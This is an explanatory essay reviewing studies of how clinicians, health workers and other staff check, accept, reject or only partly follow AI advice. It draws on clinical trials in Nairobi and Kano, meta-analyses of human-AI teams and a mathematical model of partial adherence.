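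The explanations therefore made people follow the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy still improved overall because correct advice was five times as common as wrong advice. On these figures, the explanations would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph, and concluded that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. That conclusion needs some caution because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the students were noticeably more likely than the physicians to defer to wrong advice.

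In this study, both the public and the physicians did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its answer before making their own judgement, which is the opposite of what happened at the end of the heart-sound trial. The two results are compatible if judging first helps only when the first judgement is likely to be right. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. People did much better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or irrelevant features, while the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle. A checker is most useful where the AI makes mistakes that a person would not.

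People can understand a case correctly and still accept a bad plan for it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and then recommended what to do next, with AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the residents classified the case correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They chose the right management after a wrong classification in only 4.3% of evaluations. Tests that ask only for a diagnosis may therefore overestimate how well people check plans.

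### When does a person improve on the AI?

A checker can catch errors and still make the results worse by overruling good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

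The average combines two opposite results: people and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's results on two tasks. The AI was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird task (17 of every 27), and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

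The condition for improving on the AI is simple to state. Let *b* be the share of wrong answers, *d* the share of those that the person repairs, and *f* the share of correct answers that the person spoils. The person raises accuracy only if *bd* is greater than (1 − *b*)*f*, which means

d / f > (1 − b) / b

For checking to improve on the 73% accurate AI's answers, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio has to exceed 9 if the AI is 90% accurate, and 99 if it is 99% accurate. A checker who repairs half of the 99% accurate AI's errors still lowers overall accuracy if they spoil more than about one correct answer in 200. So as AI improves, a checker with the same skills can go from making the results better to making them worse.

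This calculation weights all errors equally, but a checker who prevents one death and causes ten unnecessary blood tests may be well worth having. An accuracy score also doesn't measure hidden steering.

Newer evidence that covers generative AI shows the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them outside the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

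The 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that explained itself. The melanoma experiment shows how people can make such a gain while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes: if most of the advice is right, following it more closely raises their average score.

### When errors are rare

All these experiments used high error rates. The advice was wrong in half the cases for one of Qazi's groups, in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and in 22% of the patient messages. Researchers have a practical reason for this, because if only 1% of drafts contained an error, a physician who read 18 of them would have an 83% chance of seeing none.

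People who monitor for a signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A physician who approves 20 drafts a day from a system with a 1% error rate will see, on average, one bad draft a week, after about 99 good ones. The radiologists in the mammogram study had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began. But physicians at work can open the patient's record, call the patient or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. Catch rates in a real clinic could therefore be higher or lower than those in the laboratory.

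## What happened when clinicians reviewed AI advice on care plans?

Most of the experiments with planted errors used written cases or stored images rather than real visits. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI advice during tens of thousands of real visits. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat a wide range of conditions, from fevers to diabetes.

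### How AI Consult works

Whenever an officer finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record so far to an LLM, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may ignore. Red brings up a warning about a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before going on. The officer can then change the plan or leave it alone. If the officer changes it, the LLM checks the record again and may lift the warning.

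Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert from the tool helped clinical officer Vyonne Njeri find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. She had taken his fever and stuffy nose for a cold. The alert recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

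*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that the alerts took some work to time. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The developers also had to limit the number of red alerts, because clinicians start to ignore them when there are too many.

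### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to half of its officers, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 officers at 15 clinics. 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

After a one-month introduction, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

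These are relative reductions from a high starting rate. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. If that is a 13% reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Even when the final light for treatment was green, they found an error 34% of the time, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. The colours tracked the error rate, but a green light was weak evidence that the plan was good.

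The raters often disagreed with each other. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the raters did not know who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, but it does make the error rates themselves uncertain.

The software changed what officers did only after Penda ran a campaign to encourage its use. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each officer how their rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40%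 among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% while the tool was being introduced, which could have been chance, and 13% after the campaign began.

The campaign rewarded officers for following the advice, not for checking it. An officer whose ranking depends on clearing red alerts has a reason to follow even the wrong ones. Penda had reviewed the alerts and considered them generally good, and it found no case in its safety reports where the advice had caused harm. But the same methods could lead staff at a clinic with worse software to follow bad advice.

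Some officers may also have learned from the tool. The share of their visits that set off a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

The benefit to patients was less clear. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. OpenAI, which makes the LLM behind the tool, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

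### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured health directly. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly chose which officers had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the tool.

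Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the mix of clinics is uneven. Suppose that the tool prevents a quarter of treatment failures at each of two clinics, cutting the rate from 4% to 3% at the first and from 1.2% to 0.9% at the second. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients with the tool go to the first clinic, but only 1,000 of the 4,000 without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.5% with the tool and 1.9% without. The real mix was uneven too. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401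 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each was very uncertain.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, by the usual sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for patients who saw the same officer. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

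The notes did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. More specific measures of treatment hardly changed. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics when the officer had the tool and 79% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the LLM cost.

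#### Officers who turned down good advice

The panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Those totals set a minimum for the false rejection rate. The officers refused 232 pieces of advice outright. Even if these included all 42 bad pieces and all 40 neutral ones, the other 150 were good, which is 16% of the 918 good pieces. If following advice only in part also counts as rejecting it, the minimum is 79%.

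In the experiments with planted errors, the main concern was people accepting bad advice. Here the officers more often rejected good advice. They did not reliably stop bad advice either, since most of the harmful recommendations in the same team's earlier safety study stayed in the final notes.

Some refusals may have had good reasons that the panel could not see. An officer might skip a test because the patient couldn't afford it, but not record the reason. Other refusals may have happened because the advice came too late. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote up their visits afterwards, so an alert about a prescription might appear when the patient was already at the pharmacy.

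Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Penda audited its clinicians regularly before it had the tool, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help in developing the tool but did not help design or analyse the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### A second examination in Kano

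A panel that reads notes can judge a plan only by what the notes contain. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* compares a panel's judgement with that of a physician who has examined the same patient.

The study took place in early 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers had a three-year diploma that focuses on outreach and basic care. In each of 660 visits, a health worker questioned the patient, drafted a plan, read feedback from an LLM and revised the plan if they wished. Neither the draft nor the revised plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then saw the patient separately, chose the treatment and later rated both versions without being told which was which. A software fault at first showed the versions in the same order every time, so the researchers used only the ratings made after they corrected it, which cover about 450 patients.

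The health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of visits, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them give better care.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's feedback lowered that by less than one percentage point, a change well within the range of chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.8%, but tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

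The researchers used laboratory results as a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, including those whose physician had not ordered any. The LLM's feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests and add 27 anaemia tests. Only one of the added tests (about 4%) found anaemia, compared with 11% of all patients with a known result. Treatment did not match the test results any better after the feedback than before.

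#### Which recommendations did they follow?

The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. The researchers used another LLM, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations by whether each would bring the plan closer to the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Comparing the share of each kind that the health workers followed shows how well they told the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer from those that would have moved it away.

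| Type of recommendation | Followed if it brought the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

If the physician's plan is the standard, the health workers rejected 66% of the LLM's bad recommendations and 63% of its good ones. Checking therefore barely reduced the share of bad recommendations, from 40% of those the LLM made to 38% of those the health workers followed, excluding unclear ones. The health workers could tell good recommendations from bad for patient advice and, to a lesser extent, prescriptions, but hardly at all for tests. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

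The LLM may have given poor advice because the health workers had recorded too little. To test this, the researchers generated new feedback from notes that combined the health worker's plan with the physician's description of the patient. The recommendations about tests improved somewhat, but the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Incomplete notes therefore explain only part of the problem.

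The physicians are not a perfect standard either. Of the 49 patients with abnormal results in the tests for anaemia, the physicians had ordered a blood test for only four. So a recommendation could sometimes have been right even when it moved a plan away from the physician's.

#### Two groups of reviewers, two verdicts

Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, and two of them rated each case. The researchers had picked patients for whom the on-site physician had found serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions.

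The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of less than 4 points, which could have been due to chance. When asked which version would do less harm, the academic physicians clearly favoured the revised plans, but the on-site physicians did not.

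With so few patients, chance may explain part of this gap. The researchers traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often recommended acting on it, and the academic physicians gave the revised plans more credit for that. They may have known more about the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would succeed. The study can't show which group was right because nobody followed these patients for long enough.

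### When physicians approve an AI's whole plan

Clinicians wrote the first draft in Nairobi and Kano, whereas g-AMIE, the Google system that interviews patients but may not advise them, writes the draft itself. Vedadi and colleagues recruited 20 experienced physicians to review files on 60 simulated patients, without telling them whether each file came from the AI, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, or an early-career doctor.

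The reviewers accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, and accepted the same share from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But independent physicians rated the combined result of the file, the edits and the decision favourably in 68% of the AI's cases, compared with 43% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

The reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as four to 13 would occur about one time in 20. When early-career doctors had written the file, the edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the 60 cases.

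The AI may have left less to correct, which would explain the difference between those numbers. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors. Some of the damage may also not have affected patients. The reviewers often shortened the AI's notes by cutting its reasons for the diagnosis, which could make a file look worse without changing anyone's treatment.

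The AI's plans had more room for improvement than its diagnoses. In an automated comparison, they contained only 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers had listed as correct, though the human groups did slightly worse. Editing lowered the quality of the plans less than that of the diagnoses. Even so, the independent physicians considered the reviewers' decisions appropriate in only half of the AI's cases. When they objected, it was usually because the reviewer had not edited the notes properly.

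#### Does reviewing save time?

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's files than conducting a whole consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study with different physicians, so the saving is only a rough estimate. The AI's files took slightly longer to review than the human ones, probably because they were wordier.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports drafted by an AI. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report saving significant time, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. Reviewing a report may take about as long as writing it, though a review can save a lot of time when it replaces an interview with a patient.

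#### The step to real patients

The g-AMIE study used actors, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Google system with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with the AI up to five days before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, though one corrected the AI for describing a past operation as upcoming. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

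The researchers withheld the AI's written management plan from the physicians and the patients, so the study did not test whether physicians can check an AI's plans. Independent physicians later rated the AI's plan against that of the clinician who saw the patient, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

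The clinicians received the AI's summary and the full conversation before the appointment, but 16 of the 60 who answered the survey afterwards said they had not had a chance to look at either. In g-AMIE's simulation, the reviewers had no other work besides assessing the file, so the simulation could not measure how often busy clinicians skip the review.

Newer versions have so far improved more at diagnosis than at treatment. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot study in which the system spoke with patient actors by video. It scored 97.5% for diagnosis in an automated rating, compared with 76.2% for primary care physicians. For the treatment plan, it scored 62.5% and the physicians 67.5%, a difference too small to mean much in a pilot.

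### What counts as a good plan?

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses another standard, whether a plan follows medical guidelines. When nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI's recommendations, the share of guideline recommendations they met on specialist cases rose from 30% to 60%. The physicians were selective and made very few harmful changes. Most of the gains came from adding tests, treatments and referrals, which raise a guideline score but also cost money.

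| Study | Standard for a good plan | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Physicians reading the notes find no serious treatment error | 13% fewer errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Physicians reading the notes rate the plan as appropriate | Better ratings |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment does not fail within 14 days | No clear difference |
| *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* | A physician who examined the patient finds no error | No clear difference |
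| *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* | Academic physicians reading the notes find no error | Fewer errors in 59 selected cases |
| *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* | Treatment matches the laboratory results | No clear difference |
| *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* | The plan follows guidelines | More recommendations met |

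The AI helped whenever the judges worked from written plans or notes, but it made no clear difference when the standard was the patient's recovery, a laboratory test or the opinion of someone who had examined the patient.

### Why better notes need not mean better health

An LLM that comments on a note and a physician who later rates it both rely on what the note says, so neither can object that the plan ignores a symptom the patient never mentioned. Notes can also improve without any change in care. If an alert points out that the record contains no chest examination, a clinician who had already listened to the patient's chest can clear the alert by typing in the result. In the first Penda study, the largest improvement was in the patient's history, where a fuller record most easily earns a better score.

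Most patients in primary care also recover regardless of the plan they are given. The raters in that study found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients seen without it in the later trial. If every failure came from a treatment error and all errors were equally dangerous, preventing 13% of the errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need roughly 134,000 patients to detect that change. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of about 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference.

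Short follow-up can also hide benefits. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and his parents might have told a research assistant that he was well. Treatment for high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, which a trial with 14 days of follow-up cannot detect. The lack of a measured improvement in health is therefore weaker evidence against these tools than it first appears, but better notes do not make up for it.

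Finally, a health worker can misapply good advice when editing a plan. In Kano, the LLM told a health worker to start malaria treatment only if the patient's test was positive. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck, but for most of the clinic's patients the same edit would have led to treatment for a disease they didn't have.

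## What happens when people follow a plan only in part?

The health worker in Kano who removed the malaria test and kept the drug followed only half of a recommendation. Even an excellent plan can harm patients if staff carry out only part of it.

People may depart from a plan because they have information the system lacks, want something it doesn't account for, misunderstand the advice or distrust it. These causes often overlap, and an observer usually sees only that someone departed from the plan.

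### Merchants, packers and warehouse managers

Some of the best field evidence predates LLMs. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that the merchants overrode 71.24% of the tool's recommendations and that this reduced profitability by 5.77%.

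The average combines two opposite effects. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. A tool has little sales history for a new product, so the merchants' knowledge matters more. Based on these results, the retailer would have done best by allowing overrides only for growing products.

Packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba departed from their instructions much less often, for 5.8% of packages. An algorithm told them which box to use, but it ignored that some items fold or compress, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, call such changes information deviations. They use the term complexity deviations for cases where workers were unwilling or unable to follow the instructions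 exactly. For example, some packers switched to a larger box, perhaps because it takes less effort to fill.

Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box and adjust its instructions for those orders in advance. In a randomised field experiment, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

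Amazon has considered enforcement instead. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider investigation, reports that some of Amazon's warehouse managers have bypassed software that recommends where to assign staff. Managers asked engineers to turn the automation off, and some warehouses hid extra hours by editing time records. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that many managers thought a warehouse changes too quickly for the algorithm to make good recommendations, and worried that it would leave their own areas short of people. Managers seem to have bypassed the software because of local knowledge, a competing goal and distrust.

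According to one internal document, enforcement was the final aim for 2026, and according to another, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. Amazon disputes the report's premise. It told Business Insider that it was testing the software in a small number of US warehouses and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Companies can also learn whether such software helps without enforcement. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to one of two algorithms and left the packers free to depart from either.

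Distrust can last even when it is undeserved. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy and must take one to learn whether the machine was right. Even a perfectly rational doctor may never find out how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it some of the time. Giving people a little control seems to help. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output.

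### When the advice gets lost in conversation

People can also fail to follow good advice because they never receive it or don't recognise it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in written medical scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different LLM. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

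When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using LLMs, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher than theirs.

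In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases. So the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the original 95% before the advice reached the user, and by at least another 34 afterwards.

Some of the early loss came from the users. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the user began with only part of the necessary information. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The LLMs were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

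The later loss came mostly from people choosing badly among the LLMs' suggestions. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The models date from 2024, and the participants were neither in pain nor frightened. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle to naming conditions. A system that interviews the patient, as g-AMIE does, might lose less information at the start. Developers would still need to test it with real people. When Bean and colleagues used another LLM to play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results did not predict which scenarios real users would find hard.

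### Half the time, or halfway?

Someone with 50% adherence might follow half the recommendations exactly, or move halfway towards each one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found mostly the second pattern. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice.

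About 81% revised their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. Random assignment also let the researchers measure the effect of the advice itself, and they found that about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

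Many plans may not give a sensible result when people follow them only in part. In Nairobi, clinical officers followed only part of the advice in most red alerts, and whether that was safe depended on which part they left out. Moving savings between two sensible portfolios is different, because a saver who stops halfway probably still has a sensible portfolio.

### A new drug without its blood test

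Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a mathematical model of partial adherence. A person faces a series of situations and chooses an action in each. A policy is a rule that gives the action for every situation. The person has a usual policy, receives a recommended one, and ends up following the mixture

θ·(recommended policy) + (1 − θ)·(usual policy)

where θ is adherence, a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.7, the person has a 70% chance of following the recommendation at each decision and otherwise does what they usually do. The model doesn't depend on why they depart.

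One of the paper's examples can be told as a story about a hospital. The usual drug brings a benefit of 1 in every period, starting two periods after the decision. With a discount factor of 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, so the usual drug is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5.

A new drug brings the same lasting benefit plus a small early one worth 0.05, for a total of 0.55. But it requires a follow-up blood test, and without the test, the patient suffers a harm of 1 per period instead of the lasting benefit, so the total is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. The old drug doesn't require this test, so staff don't usually order it.

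An AI that assumes perfect adherence will recommend the new drug with the test. If θ is 0.5, half of the patients get the old drug. A quarter get the new drug and the test, and a quarter get the new drug alone. The average result is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.25 × (−0.45) = 0.275

which is little more than half of what the hospital achieved before it had the AI. For any level of adherence, the average is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

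| Adherence (θ) | Average result |
|---|---|
| 0% (usual practice) | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 75% | 0.350 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 95% | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.550 |

Even at 90% adherence, the hospital would do better without the plan. Patients do well if staff ignore the plan or follow all of it, but they are harmed when staff follow the plan's first step and then take their usual second step.

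This result depends on how the departures are spread. In the model, each decision is a separate chance to depart from the plan. If instead half of the staff followed the whole plan and the other half ignored it, overall adherence would still be 50%, but the average result would be 0.525, better than usual practice. An overall adherence rate therefore can't show whether a plan is helping.

In this example, if a share θ of patients get the new drug and a share φ of those get the blood test, the average is 0.5 + θ(φ − 0.95). The plan helps whenever more than 95% of the patients who start the drug also get the test, however few start it. A hospital could exceed 95% by having its software order the test automatically with the drug, which would do more good than persuading more doctors to prescribe the drug.

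#### A real drug that needed follow-up

Something similar may have happened with spironolactone, although no AI was involved. A trial published in 1999 found that the drug reduced deaths among patients with severe heart failure by 30%, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*. It can also raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, especially when taken with other common heart drugs, so patients need blood tests.

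Doctors quickly began to prescribe spironolactone more. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004) found that hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000 patients and deaths from it from 0.3 to 2 per 1,000, while deaths from all causes did not fall.

Doctors often left out the follow-up. *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy* examined 10,546 UK patients who started spironolactone or a similar drug between 2004 and 2014, and only 3,291 of them (31%) had blood monitoring within two weeks. Doctors also gave the drug to patients whom the trial would have excluded, who made up 31% of patients in a US study described by *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*. These figures show how a treatment that works in a trial can do much worse when doctors adopt only part of the trial's procedure,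 though they don't measure how many of the deaths were due to missed tests.

### How large can the loss be?

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when people only partly follow the plan that is best under perfect adherence, they can end up worse off than under their usual practice, and the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a problem in which they lose at least that much.

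The proof uses the same example with a discount factor closer to 1, so that the distant future counts for more. The benefit of the new drug's early bonus stays small, but the harm from a missed test continues indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, usual practice is worth 98.01 and the plan followed fully is worth 98.11, a gain of 0.10. At 99% adherence, the plan is worth about 96.17, a loss of 1.84 compared with usual practice.

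This is a worst-case result, and it requires a problem chosen to produce it. The total value also grows as the discount factor rises, so the loss at 99% adherence is less than 2% of what usual practice achieves. In the paper's simulations, ignoring partial adherence reduced performance by up to 13.34% of the best achievable result for a machine that needs repairs, and by up to 6.52% in a simplified medical problem.

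When each decision in a plan doesn't affect the next, following only some of them just reduces the plan's benefit. For example, a doctor who follows good advice about antibiotics for half of their patients gets about half of the improvement. Following only part of a plan is dangerous when one step is safe only if a later step is also carried out.

### When departures help

People who follow only part of a flawed plan can do better than people who follow all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this by changing one number in their example. Suppose that, for patients on the new drug, the staff's usual second step brings a benefit of 3 per period instead of 1, which makes it better than the test the plan recommends. At 50% adherence, the average result is 0.775, compared with 0.5 for usual practice and 0.55 for the full plan. This can happen only when neither the plan nor usual practice is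 the best available policy.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors improved on an AI's advice for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommended combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. On past records, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions but were less reliable in complex cases. The researchers gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and compared their choices with ratings by five sepsis experts.

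Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received no advice made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time. The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that weak advice was better than none. But by not always following the advice, the physicians avoided many of the suboptimal choices it would have led to.

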